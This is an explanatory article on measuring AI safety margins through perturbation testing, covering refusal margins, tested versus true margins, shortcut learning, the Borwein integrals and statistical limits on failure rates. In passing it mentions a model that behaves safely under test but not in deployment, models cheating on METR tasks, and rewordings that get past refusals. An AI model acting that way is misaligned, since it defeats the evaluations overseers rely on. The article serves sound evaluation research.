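# Safety margins under perturbation testing: telling genuine robustness from patterns that hold only for the tested cases

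## What a safety margin is and how perturbation tests measure it

A perturbation test changes a system's inputs, settings or internal weights and checks whether the system still behaves acceptably. The safety margin is how far the system is from behaving unacceptably. In machine learning, "margin" refers to several quantities. A tester who runs a finite number of tests can easily overestimate the safety margin.

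A *safety property* is a condition that a model's behaviour must meet to count as safe, such as refusing to explain how to break into a neighbour's house. A *perturbation* is any change the tester makes to see whether the property still holds, such as translating the request into French, adding spelling mistakes, raising the sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's word choices are) or retraining some of the weights. The *perturbation set* contains every change that a robustness claim covers, whether or not anyone has tried it. A *counterexample* is a change in that set that makes the model violate the safety property, such as a rewording that gets it to explain the break-in.

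Whether a safety claim is true depends on which perturbations the set includes. A model may refuse a request however a user words it in English, but answer it in another language. The tester also has to exclude changes that alter what the user is asking for. If a rewording turns the request into a question about how locksmiths test their own locks, a helpful answer isn't a counterexample, because the safety property doesn't apply to that question.

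For image classifiers researchers usually draw the boundary with a number. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, a set of test cases for programs that verify neural networks, use the standard form. They take a region $C$ containing every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most $\epsilon$, and a score $h$ that has to stay above zero throughout:

$$\forall x \in C: \; h(x) > 0.$$

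A counterexample is then any $x$ in $C$ with $h(x) \le 0$. English sentences have no equally natural $\epsilon$, so anyone making a claim about refusals has to describe the perturbation set in words.

### Three quantities called a margin

The simplest quantity is slack in an output score. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible label and picks the label with the highest one. Its slack is the correct label's score minus the best rival's. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) writes it as

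$$M(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x),$$

where $y$ is the true label and $f_j(x)$ the score of label $j$. It is positive when the classifier is right, and it describes the original input only. Zhou and colleagues use the same difference as their $h$, but require it to stay positive at every point of the region.

A chat model has no label "refuse", so researchers build the score out of words. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) uses the first token, the first word or word fragment of the reply. Refusals tend to start with openers like "I'm sorry", compliant answers with openers like "Sure". With $R$ for the list of refusal openers, $A$ for the list of compliance openers and $s_i$ for the score of opener $i$, the refusal margin is

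$$G = \ln \frac{\sum_{i \in R} \exp(s_i)}{\sum_{i \in A} \exp(s_i)}.$$

The highest score on each list dominates its sum, so $G$ is roughly the highest refusal-opener score minus the highest compliance-opener score. In stored answers from one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, all 300 refusals began with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I".

Other researchers compute the margin differently. *Steering to Say No* (2026) compares refusal words with the rest of the vocabulary, and uses the result to detect shifts that a yes-or-no refusal rate misses. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) subtract refusal from compliance, so a positive value means the model leans towards complying. They also warn that a positive value does not mean the same thing on Qwen as on Llama, so models cannot be ranked by their raw margins.

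A reply's opening words also predict the rest of it imperfectly. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scores a small Llama model by the probability that its reply starts with "I can't". About 88% of the refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 replies began that way. On a balanced sample, the score reached an AUROC of 0.764, meaning that a randomly chosen refused prompt outscored a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time. A refusal margin in these units therefore measures a proxy for the safety property.

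Distance to the nearest failure is a different thing, and it lives in the input. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, define this input margin as the size of the smallest change that flips the model's decision:

$$d_{in}(x) = \inf\{\lVert\delta\rVert : \hat{y}(x+\delta) \neq \hat{y}(x)\},$$

where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the label the model picks and $\lVert\delta\rVert$ the size of the change. For a prompt, one could count replaced words: if the smallest edit that gets the burglary instructions changes four words, the distance is four. (Someone who counts characters, or measures similarity of meaning, gets another distance and perhaps another nearest failure.) Computing the exact value for a deep network is intractable. What a tester can do is find some failing input, and then the nearest failure is at that distance or closer.

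Regulators and developers use "margin" for a third quantity, the gap between a measured result and a danger threshold. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice for general-purpose AI released on July 10, 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. Developers who sign it define risk tiers and incorporate a "safety margin" when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, evaluations that failed to draw out everything the model can do, and people getting around safeguards. To address the same concern, Google DeepMind now has "tracked" capability levels that trigger assessment and mitigation before a model reaches the critical level, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

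METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, provided a worked example in November 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a human expert needs) that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then made a pessimistic extrapolation of OpenAI's progress, which gave 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026, and judged that most reasonable versions of the projection would stay under 20 hours. It considered even 20 hours too low for catastrophic risk through automated AI research or through models that copy and sustain themselves, provided the trend did not break. METR gave no exact figure for the dangerous level, so the safety margin is known to be large but cannot be calculated exactly. The margin also depends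 on how analysts estimate the time horizon. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the model's estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting runs in which the model cheated as successes raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes.

Slack and distance describe how close one behaviour is to breaking, while the gap to a threshold describes how much a model can do. A model with a large gap can still refuse a request but comply the first time it is reworded.

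### When slack can stand in for distance

Measuring slack takes one run of the model, while measuring distance takes a search, so inferring distance from slack would save computation. A proof sometimes justifies this inference, as in *FragileFlow* (2026). Suppose a perturbation changes no output score by more than $\epsilon$. The correct label's score falls by at most $\epsilon$ and the best rival's rises by at most $\epsilon$, so the slack shrinks by at most $2\epsilon$. With a slack of 3, the correct label therefore keeps the highest score under any perturbation that moves every score by less than 1.5.

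A single run doesn't show how far the scores will move when the input changes. A model can have a slack of 3 on an input that is very close to one where it fails. It would help to know a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. Ngnawé and colleagues note that $d_{out}(x) \le L \, d_{in}(x)$ then holds, where $d_{out}$ is the slack and $d_{in}$ is the distance to the nearest failure, so a slack of 3 with $L = 10$ puts the nearest failure at least 0.3 away. However, computing $L$ for a deep network is NP-hard, and even a known $L$ gives only a minimum distance, so ranking inputs by slack may not rank them by distance to failure. With $L = 10$, one input could have slack 2 and distance 0.4 while another has slack 1 and distance 0.9. Both satisfy the inequality, but the input with more slack is nearer to failure.

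Getting the order right is what the same authors call *margin consistency*. A model is margin-consistent if, for any two inputs,

$$d_{in}(x_1) \le d_{in}(x_2) \iff d_{out}(x_1) \le d_{out}(x_2).$$

They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for slack to separate fragile inputs from robust ones at every distance threshold. If the two orders agree, the slack of an input exactly at the threshold serves as the cut-off. If the orders disagree on some pair of inputs, a threshold between their distances makes one fragile and the other robust. The fragile input then has more slack than the robust one, so no cut-off on slack can classify both correctly.

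Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether real models satisfy the condition. For 32 image classifiers, all trained to resist attack, they searched for the smallest label-changing perturbation of each of 10,000 test images. They compared the resulting distances with the slacks using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For 30 of the models, $\tau$ was between 0.68 and 0.85. For the other two, it was 0.28 and 0.43, and a cut-off that caught 95% of the fragile images also flagged about 83% of the robust ones, compared with 12 to 33% for the other 30 models.

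A model can have this problem and still be robust overall. The model with $\tau = 0.43$ had the third-best accuracy under attack of the 19 models trained on the same data. Both exceptions came from training methods that enlarge the input margin directly, which may be why slack stopped tracking it, but two models are too few to be sure. Training a small extra network to predict distance partly repaired the ranking, bringing $\tau$ to 0.57 and 0.62, but this requires measuring distances by attack first.

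Those distances are upper bounds. If the search overshoots more on some images than on others, $\tau$ partly measures that difference in overshoot. Robust accuracy estimated from the distances differed from the estimate given by a standard ensemble of attacks by an average of 1.3 points on one dataset and 0.48 on the other, so the overshoot was probably small at the one distance where the two were compared.

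*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), a study of 84 trained image classifiers, suggests why slack often predicts which labels ordinary perturbations will flip. On clean images, how far a perturbation moved the scores had almost no correlation with slack (−0.02 for the convolutional networks). When perturbations move every image's scores by about the same amount on average, the labels that flip are mostly those with little slack. That average may not hold when an attacker picks the most damaging perturbation for each image.

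All of this concerns image classifiers. For the chat model, first-token slack can substitute for distance only after someone has measured both on the same prompts and found that they rank the prompts alike. Until then, a high refusal score applies only to the wording that was tested.

### The true margin and the tested margin

Let $P$ be the perturbation set, $T$ the finite part of it that somebody has tested, and $h(p)$ the slack after perturbation $p$. The true margin and the tested margin are

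$$m_{true} = \min_{p \in P} h(p), \qquad m_{test} = \min_{p \in T} h(p).$$

(Some infinite sets have no minimum, so the infimum, or greatest lower bound, replaces it, and the results below still hold.) Every tested perturbation is also in $P$, so the lowest score in $P$ is at most the lowest score in $T$, and $m_{test} \ge m_{true}$. The two are equal only if the tests include a worst case.

The following invented scores are the refusal score minus the compliance score for each of the six rewordings of the burglary request that make up the perturbation set. The tester ran the first five.

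| Rewording | Slack | Lowest slack so far |
|---|---|---|
| Polite request | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Spelling mistakes | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| French translation | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Scene in a novel | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Formal letter | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Past tense (untested) | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The true margin is −0.6, but the tested margin is 1.4 because the model refused all five rewordings tested and fails on another one in the set. The right-hand column can only fall or stay level as tests accumulate, so stopping early can overstate the margin but never understate it. This is true of a minimum but not of an average, which can move either way when a case is left out. The average slack over all six rewordings is 2.6; leaving out the past tense raises it to 3.3, while leaving out the spelling mistakes instead lowers it to 2.1.

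Testing can likewise overstate the distance to the nearest failure, because the nearest failure found may be farther away than the nearest one that exists. Passing tests, however many, do not establish robustness in the untested part of $P$ unless there is a reason to expect the results to carry over to it, although a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim of robustness. If the refusals depend on a feature that the untested wordings lack (a coincidental pattern), more tests of the same kind will not reduce the overstatement.

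The inequality assumes correct measurement. A judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether a reply was safe, may mistake a clumsy refusal for compliance and report a false counterexample. Random noise also lowers the tested margin, because the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be one that noise has lowered. Either error can make the reported margin too small. Repeating the measurement can expose these errors, but rerunning the same five tests cannot show the result of a sixth.

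Zhou and colleagues built such cases by training networks to misclassify one chosen input inside the region while resisting attack elsewhere. They then threw out every planted failure that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 counterexamples across 26 networks. In each case, the attack's tested margin is positive, but the true margin is zero or below. They had to keep the planted failures shallow, with margins only slightly below zero, because attacks found deeper ones more easily.

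There are four ways to look for failures. Random sampling draws perturbations from the set at random, which allows a statistical estimate of how common failures are. In systematic variation, the tester picks factors such as language, tone or length and tries planned values of each. Adversarial search uses the scores from earlier attempts to choose the next one, aiming for the lowest score it can find. Proof uses a mathematical argument to cover the whole set at once. A successful proof produces a certificate, which can put a lower bound on the true margin, while testing gives only an upper bound.

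## When a pattern holds only for the tested cases

Suppose a tester has searched by one or more of these methods and found no failure. Four premises lead from there to the conclusion that the system will be safe in use:

1. *Detection*: if a tested case had failed, the tester would have noticed.
2. *Coverage*: the tested cases represent the perturbation set, or include its worst members.
3. *Scope*: the perturbation set contains what the system will meet in use.
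4. *Sameness*: the system behaves in use as it does under test.

If the tests would catch any failure that occurred (detection), then finding no failures means that no tested case failed. If the tested cases also cover the stated set (coverage), this result extends to the whole set, although a sample that is merely representative supports only the weaker claim that failures are rare. If both premises hold and the tests include the worst cases, the margin is real for that set. It may still be of little use, because the set may leave out ordinary situations (scope) or the deployed system may differ from the tested one (sameness).

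Each premise can fail while the other three hold. The detection premise would fail, for example, if a judge program counted every reply beginning "I'm sorry" as a refusal, and the model replied "I'm sorry to hear you've lost your key" and then explained how to break into the house. The program would record a pass even though the tester had run the right case.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, provide an example for coverage. They asked language models which of two things to deal with first, such as a cat jumping down onto a thick carpet or a porcelain cup falling towards tiles. They also wrote two control sets of ten prompts each. In one set a sturdy object, such as a rubber ball, replaces the person or animal, and in the other the person or animal is in real danger. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the side facing the greater physical damage in all 80 control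 responses, but in only 68.77% of its responses to the 285 main prompts. Someone who had run only the controls would have concluded that the model always follows the larger physical risk. (Li and colleagues don't claim that saving the cup is morally right, so what broke here was a pattern of behaviour and not a safety property.)

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. A tester could have checked every scan from the original hospitals without finding the problem.

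Suppose a company tests a model and then, to save memory, serves a compressed copy with rounded weights. The copy might answer a prompt that the original refused. A model that recognises when it is being tested could also refuse a prompt in testing and answer it in deployment, with no change to its weights.

### The Borwein integrals

Mathematics has an example of coverage failing in which the cause is known exactly. Borwein and Borwein (2001), in *Some Remarkable Properties of Sinc and Related Integrals*, studied integrals of products of the function $\operatorname{sinc}(x) = \sin(x)/x$, with $\operatorname{sinc}(0) = 1$. The simplest of them are

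$$\int_0^\infty \operatorname{sinc}(x)\,dx = \frac{\pi}{2}, \qquad \int_0^\infty \operatorname{sinc}(x)\operatorname{sinc}\!\left(\frac{x}{3}\right)dx = \frac{\pi}{2}.$$

Adding the factors $\operatorname{sinc}(x/5)$, $\operatorname{sinc}(x/7)$ and so on up to $\operatorname{sinc}(x/13)$ gives five more integrals, and each of them is also exactly $\pi/2$. The eighth, which adds $\operatorname{sinc}(x/15)$, is not. Baillie, Borwein and Borwein (2007), in *Surprising Sinc Sums and Integrals*, give its exact value as

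$$\pi\left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{6879714958723010531}{935615849440640907310521750000}\right) \approx \frac{\pi}{2} - 2.3 \times 10^{-11}.$$

This number and $\pi/2$ both round to 1.5707963268 at ten decimal places. According to Majumdar and Trizac (2019), in *When random walkers help solving intriguing integrals*, the discrepancy first turned up in a numerical computation, and people attributed it to a software bug. The counterexample was therefore nearly missed even after it had been computed.

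A theorem explains the break. Let $a_0$ be the largest of the positive coefficients $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_N$. Then

$$\int_0^\infty \prod_{k=0}^{N} \operatorname{sinc}(a_k x)\,dx = \frac{\pi}{2a_0} \quad \text{whenever} \quad a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_N < a_0.$$

Here $a_0 = 1$ and the other coefficients are 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on, so the pattern holds as long as those fractions add up to less than 1.

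| Last factor | Sum of coefficients after the first | Room left below 1 | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| sinc(x) | 0 | 1 | π/2 |
| sinc(x/3) | 0.333 | 0.667 | π/2 |
| sinc(x/5) | 0.533 | 0.467 | π/2 |
| sinc(x/7) | 0.676 | 0.324 | π/2 |
| sinc(x/9) | 0.787 | 0.213 | π/2 |
| sinc(x/11) | 0.878 | 0.122 | π/2 |
| sinc(x/13) | 0.955 | 0.045 | π/2 |
| sinc(x/15) | 1.022 | −0.022 | π/2 − 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

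The third column is a margin that shrinks at every step, while the integral in the fourth column stays the same to every decimal place. A tester therefore could not have inferred the margin from the integrals or seen any early sign of trouble in them.

Majumdar and Trizac explain the condition by imagining a huge crowd of people who all start at the point 0 on a line. Each person first moves a random distance of up to 1, left or right, which spreads the crowd evenly between −1 and 1. The next random step is at most 1/3 long, the one after that at most 1/5, and so on. The integral equals $\pi$ times the density of the crowd at 0. In the middle of an evenly spread crowd, as many people arrive at each step as leave, so the density there stays at 1/2. It can change only once the effect of the crowd's edge, one unit away, reaches 0, which requires the maximum lengths of the later steps to add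 up to more than 1. The "room left" in the table is how far the evenly spread part of the crowd extends on either side of 0.

The picture also explains why the first failure is so small. At the eighth integral, the later steps can add up to only 0.022 more than the distance to the edge, so they change the result only if all seven are nearly as long as possible and in the same direction. In the exact formula, this overshoot is raised to the seventh power.

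Knowing the cause also lets one delay or remove the failure. Multiplying every integrand by $\cos(x)$ changes the largest coefficient from 1 to 2, because $\cos(x)\operatorname{sinc}(x) = \operatorname{sinc}(2x)$. The remaining coefficients can now add up to almost 2 before the pattern fails, and Majumdar and Trizac report that it survives until the 57th integral. Replacing the coefficients 1, 1/3, 1/5, ... with 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., a series Baillie and colleagues also give, removes the failure altogether. The terms after the first never add up to more than about 0.645, so the integral is $\pi/2$ however many factors one includes. The first seven integrals in this series equal the first seven Borwein integrals, so testing those seven cases cannot distinguish a pattern that fails on the next case from one that never fails.

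Testing an eighth case would have shown that the Borwein pattern fails, but other patterns hold for many more cases. Baillie and colleagues describe a related identity, between a sum and an integral, that holds for the first 40,248 factors added and fails at the next one, by less than $10^{-226576}$. With the reciprocals of the primes as coefficients, the identity first fails after roughly $10^{176}$ factors, which is too many for anyone to find the failure by trying cases.

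### The strong law of small numbers

The mathematician Richard Guy (1988) presented 35 patterns of this sort, mostly from number theory, in support of what he called the strong law of small numbers: "There aren't enough small numbers to meet the many demands made of them." Thousands of different rules produce sequences that start with small numbers, so many of these sequences start with the same ones.

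A well-known case comes from drawing points on a circle and joining every pair with a straight line, taking care that no three lines cross at the same point inside. One point leaves the circle in one piece, and two, three, four and five points cut it into 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Six points give 31. The number of regions for $n$ points is

$$\binom{n}{4} + \binom{n}{2} + 1,$$

which is the sum of the first five entries in row $n-1$ of Pascal's triangle, counting the top row as row 0. The whole row adds up to $2^{n-1}$. With five points or fewer, the row has no more than five entries, so the two totals agree. With six points, the row is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, and the formula leaves out the last 1.

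The five refusals of the burglary request in the earlier table are ambiguous in the same way. They fit both the rule "refuse to explain break-ins" and the rule "refuse to explain break-ins that haven't happened yet". The two rules differ only on the past-tense rewording, which wasn't tested.

The glossary entry *law of small numbers* advises looking for a proof, or at least a heuristic argument, before believing that a pattern continues. Zeilberger (2016) cautioned in *Why the Cautionary Tales Supplied by Richard Guy's Strong Law* that this warning can be taken too far. Five values are enough to settle the circle problem for every $n$ if one already knows that the answer is a polynomial in $n$ of degree at most four. Only one such polynomial fits the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. MathWorld's *Strong Law of Small Numbers* gives it as $(n^4 - 6n^3 + 23n^2 - 18n + 24)/24$, and its next value is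 31, whereas doubling would give 32. A few tested cases can therefore establish that a pattern holds for the untested ones if we know enough about how they are connected. For a language model's refusals, nobody has knowledge comparable to the bound on the polynomial's degree.

### Overfitting, shortcuts and underspecification

Machine learning has several terms for good results that don't last, and these are easy to confuse with a coincidental pattern. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate two of these terms with a toy problem. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right.

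A network that had merely memorised those pictures would fail on new ones drawn in the same way. This is *overfitting*, and an ordinary test on held-out data reveals it. Their network passed that test but dropped to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned the shapes' positions instead of their appearance. This is *shortcut learning*, in which a network learns a rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller than the stars, and no test on similar pictures could have shown whether the network was using position, shape or pixel count.

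Experimenters have had this trouble with animals too. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story, from a personal communication, about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour. Rats have poor colour vision, and these rats turned out to be smelling the paint.

Whether a shortcut is a coincidental pattern depends on the perturbation set. If the set contains stars in every position and the tester tried only the usual two positions, the network's success is a coincidental pattern. If the set contains only pictures laid out like the training data, the position rule is genuinely robust throughout the set, and the premise about scope is the one that fails. Coincidental patterns can also arise without learning, as the Borwein integrals show.

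*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data. The paper illustrates this with a simple model of an epidemic, in which $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. The values $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 1.2$ with $D = 1$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 and fit the first weeks equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 1.5% in the second.

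D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same thing in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate random choices. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, 24 times as large. A copy's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the altered images.

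The effect varied considerably between alterations. When the images were only brighter, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. A larger classifier pretrained on far more images varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated images (0.8 points), but more on images with altered contrast (1.9 points against 0.8). More data and a bigger model evidently hadn't removed the problem, and had partly moved it to other alterations.

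Shortcuts can depend on the seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, and their scores all closely matched human ratings. They then measured how strongly each version associated professions with women or men. The correlation between those associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions.

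Comparing copies of a model trained with different seeds can help diagnose a failure. Some skin-cancer classifiers relied on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink carries information about the doctor's judgement, so any classifier that makes full use of the training data will use it, and retraining with a new seed should produce the same defect. If the copies behave differently, the training data didn't determine which pattern the model learned.

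These results are from 2020 and come from models far smaller than today's, so the size of the spread may be different in a current chat model. Training a frontier model 50 times to find out would be extremely expensive. The same reasoning still applies to current models, because a tested margin belongs to one particular set of weights. If a developer retrains the model by the same recipe and gets the same score on the old tests, the true margin may still have changed.

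Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) argued in *Be Persistent* that shortcut learning is a shared cause of poor generalisation, failures on new kinds of data and vulnerability to attack, so a single method might detect all three. They proposed using topology, the mathematics of shape, to look for shortcuts, but they offered a roadmap rather than a working detector. Testers still have to think of a feature, such as the position of the stars or the smell of the paint, before they can vary it.

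### Robust for reasons nobody knows

A system may also be robust throughout the perturbation set without anyone knowing why. The integrals with coefficients 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on all equalled $\pi/2$ before anybody proved it. Tests, proofs and explanations are evidence of robustness, which depends only on the system and the set. It would be a mistake to dismiss an unexplained run of successes as coincidence, because an unidentified cause may extend to every case.

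The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. According to Law, in *the strong law of small numbers*, computers have confirmed this for numbers up to around $3 \times 10^{20}$, but nobody is close to a proof. Law concludes that the evidence "means nothing at all" compared with the infinitely many numbers left. That seems too strong. Although the checks guarantee nothing about larger numbers, they establish the conjecture for the tested range, so anyone who uses only numbers in that range will never meet a counterexample.

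It is possible to be certain that a pattern holds without being able to explain it. Baillie and colleagues found several identities by experiment and proved four of them by a calculation, while admitting that "a good explanation has eluded us". Exhaustive testing can also provide certainty without an explanation when the set of cases is small and finite. If the burglary request had only six permitted rewordings and the model had refused all six, the tests would have covered every case without any theory of why it refused, although detecting failures would still depend on the judge.

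Most perturbation sets for language models are far too large to test in full, and most claims about refusals have no proof. An explanation helps because it gives a reason to expect the untested cases to go the same way. Asking the model may not provide one, since its stated reasons may have little to do with its choice. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B on eight scenes picked for especially high rates of choosing the low-risk person or animal. When allowed to reason first, the model always judged correctly which side was at greater risk, but it still chose the low-risk person or animal 57.81% of the time. Deleting the stated judgement from the conversation had no detectable effect on what it chose.

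Changing the suspected cause is more informative. When Li and colleagues inserted the rule that people or animals come before property into the reasoning of four models, choices of the person or animal rose by 19 to 38 percentage points. Matched reminders of the physical facts lowered those choices by 0.7 to 5.2 points. Where three Qwen models had produced the rule themselves, removing it lowered those choices by about 10 to 15 points. This is good evidence that the rule is part of the cause, and it suggests looking for the behaviour in other prompts that elicit the rule. The evidence is much weaker than the theorem about the integrals, because removing the rule left much of the behaviour in place and no condition like "the sum stays below 1" marks where the behaviour begins.

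The same uncertainty applies to a model that has refused every harmful request so far. The refusals might come from something that holds for all rewordings, or the model might resemble the networks with planted failures. Without a proof, an exhaustive test or a well-supported explanation for the refusals, the tester can report the tested margin and the cases used to measure it.

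## How many tests a claim about rare failures needs

A tester who draws cases at random can report an upper bound on the failure rate as well as a tested margin, even if none of the cases fail.

Let $p$ be the probability that a randomly drawn case fails. A single test comes out clean with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent tests all come out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a long clean run takes remarkable luck. Testers commonly rule out every $p$ that would require luck of less than one chance in 20, and the borderline value solves

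$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking natural logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | about 450,000 |
| 59 | 5% | about 50,000 |
| 299 | 1% | about 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
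| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

The first row would apply to the five refusals of the burglary request if the tester had drawn those rewordings at random. The last row follows a general rule that a tester needs about $3N$ runs without a failure to support a claim of less than one expected failure in $N$ uses. A developer who expects a billion queries would have to run about three billion tests before making that claim about them.

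The 95% confidence belongs to the procedure. If the true rate were above the limit, a clean run this long would happen less than 5% of the time. That isn't the same as a 95% probability that this particular system is below the limit, which also depends on what one believed beforehand. (Someone who considered every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely would get almost the same limit, with $n+1$ in place of $n$.)

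Nuclear engineers get the number 59 from a formula that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. They run a reactor simulation 59 times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs and record the highest value of an output such as temperature. They can then be 95% confident that at most 5% of all possible runs would exceed that value. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

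The highest of 59 results is a cautious estimate of the 95th percentile. In a normal distribution, that percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. In *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) found that the highest of 59 results averaged 2.313 standard deviations above the mean. They recommended running 153 simulations and taking the fourth highest result, which averaged 1.989. Any tested margin can miss the worst case, though, so the true margin may be negative even after 59 clean runs.

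If some runs fail, the same claim needs more runs. To support the claim that the failure rate is below 5%, a tester needs 93 runs with at most one failure, 124 with at most two or 153 with at most three. The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance. Someone who plans 59 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 93 has two chances to pass, which raises the probability of accepting a system with a 5% failure rate from just under 5% to about 7.5%.

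Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, apply this kind of calculation to image classifiers. A classifier is *probabilistically robust* on an image if at most a small share $\kappa$ of the permitted perturbations make it choose the wrong label. To check this, they draw $n$ perturbations at random, count the $k$ failures and compute

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\kappa^i(1-\kappa)^{n-i},$$

the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures if the rate were exactly $\kappa$. They accept the claim if the result is at most 0.05. With no failures the sum is $(1-\kappa)^n$, which is the zero-failure bound again. With two failures in 30 draws and $\kappa = 1\%$ it is 0.9967, so the data don't support the claim.

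This property is much weaker than having no counterexample. By Mu and Lim's count, even a small image of a handwritten digit can have more than $10^{200}$ permitted neighbours, so a tiny share of them is still an enormous number. Mu and Lim prefer tower robustness, the probability that the classifier is right on a random perturbation of a random image. This measure doesn't require choosing $\kappa$, but a value of 99.9% could mean that every image fails on one perturbation in a thousand, or that one image in a thousand always fails.

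### What the bound assumes

The $3/n$ limit holds only if the tester draws independent cases from the distribution that the system encounters in use and notices every failure.

Test prompts for language models are often not independent. Suppose a tester collects 50 harmful requests and writes 20 rewordings of each, and the model refuses all 1,000 prompts. Treating the prompts as independent gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. But if all 20 rewordings of a request succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively run only 50 tests, and the limit is 5.8%.

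Real rewordings probably fall between these extremes. Let $w$ be the share of requests on which the model is weak, and $q$ the probability that any one rewording of a weak request gets a harmful answer. The overall failure rate is $wq$, and the limiting value of $w$ solves

$$\left(1 - w + w(1-q)^{20}\right)^{50} = 0.05.$$

The limit on the failure rate is 0.66% with $q = 0.1$, 2.9% with $q = 0.5$, and 5.8% with $q = 1$. A tester who sees no failures cannot estimate $q$ from the run, so the cautious choice is to count requests and ignore the number of rewordings. In the extreme case, running a single prompt 1,000 times can support a claim about that prompt, but it counts as only one sample for a claim about prompts in general.

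Even independently drawn test prompts can come from a different distribution than users' prompts. For example, a model might never fail in English but fail on 2% of French prompts. If 1% of the test prompts are French, the failure rate under test is 0.02%, and 1,000 tests find no failures about 82% of the time. The tester then reports an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. But if half the users write in French, the model fails on 1% of user prompts, more than three times the reported limit. The limit also doesn't apply to attackers, who look for failures instead of sampling at random.

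When a judge misses some failures, the upper limit on the failure rate must be divided by the fraction it catches. If a judge catches only half of the harmful replies, 1,000 runs with no detected failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%.

### Why testing cannot establish ultra-low failure rates

Some systems must be so reliable that no feasible number of tests could show that they are. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight control, where the probability of failure may have to be as low as $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

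Butler and Finelli then examined two ways of reaching the target with less testing. One is to fix bugs as they appear, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve. In one program, the rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the target is about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the failure rates reaches the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. This also assumes that the same trend continues far below any failure rate anyone has measured.

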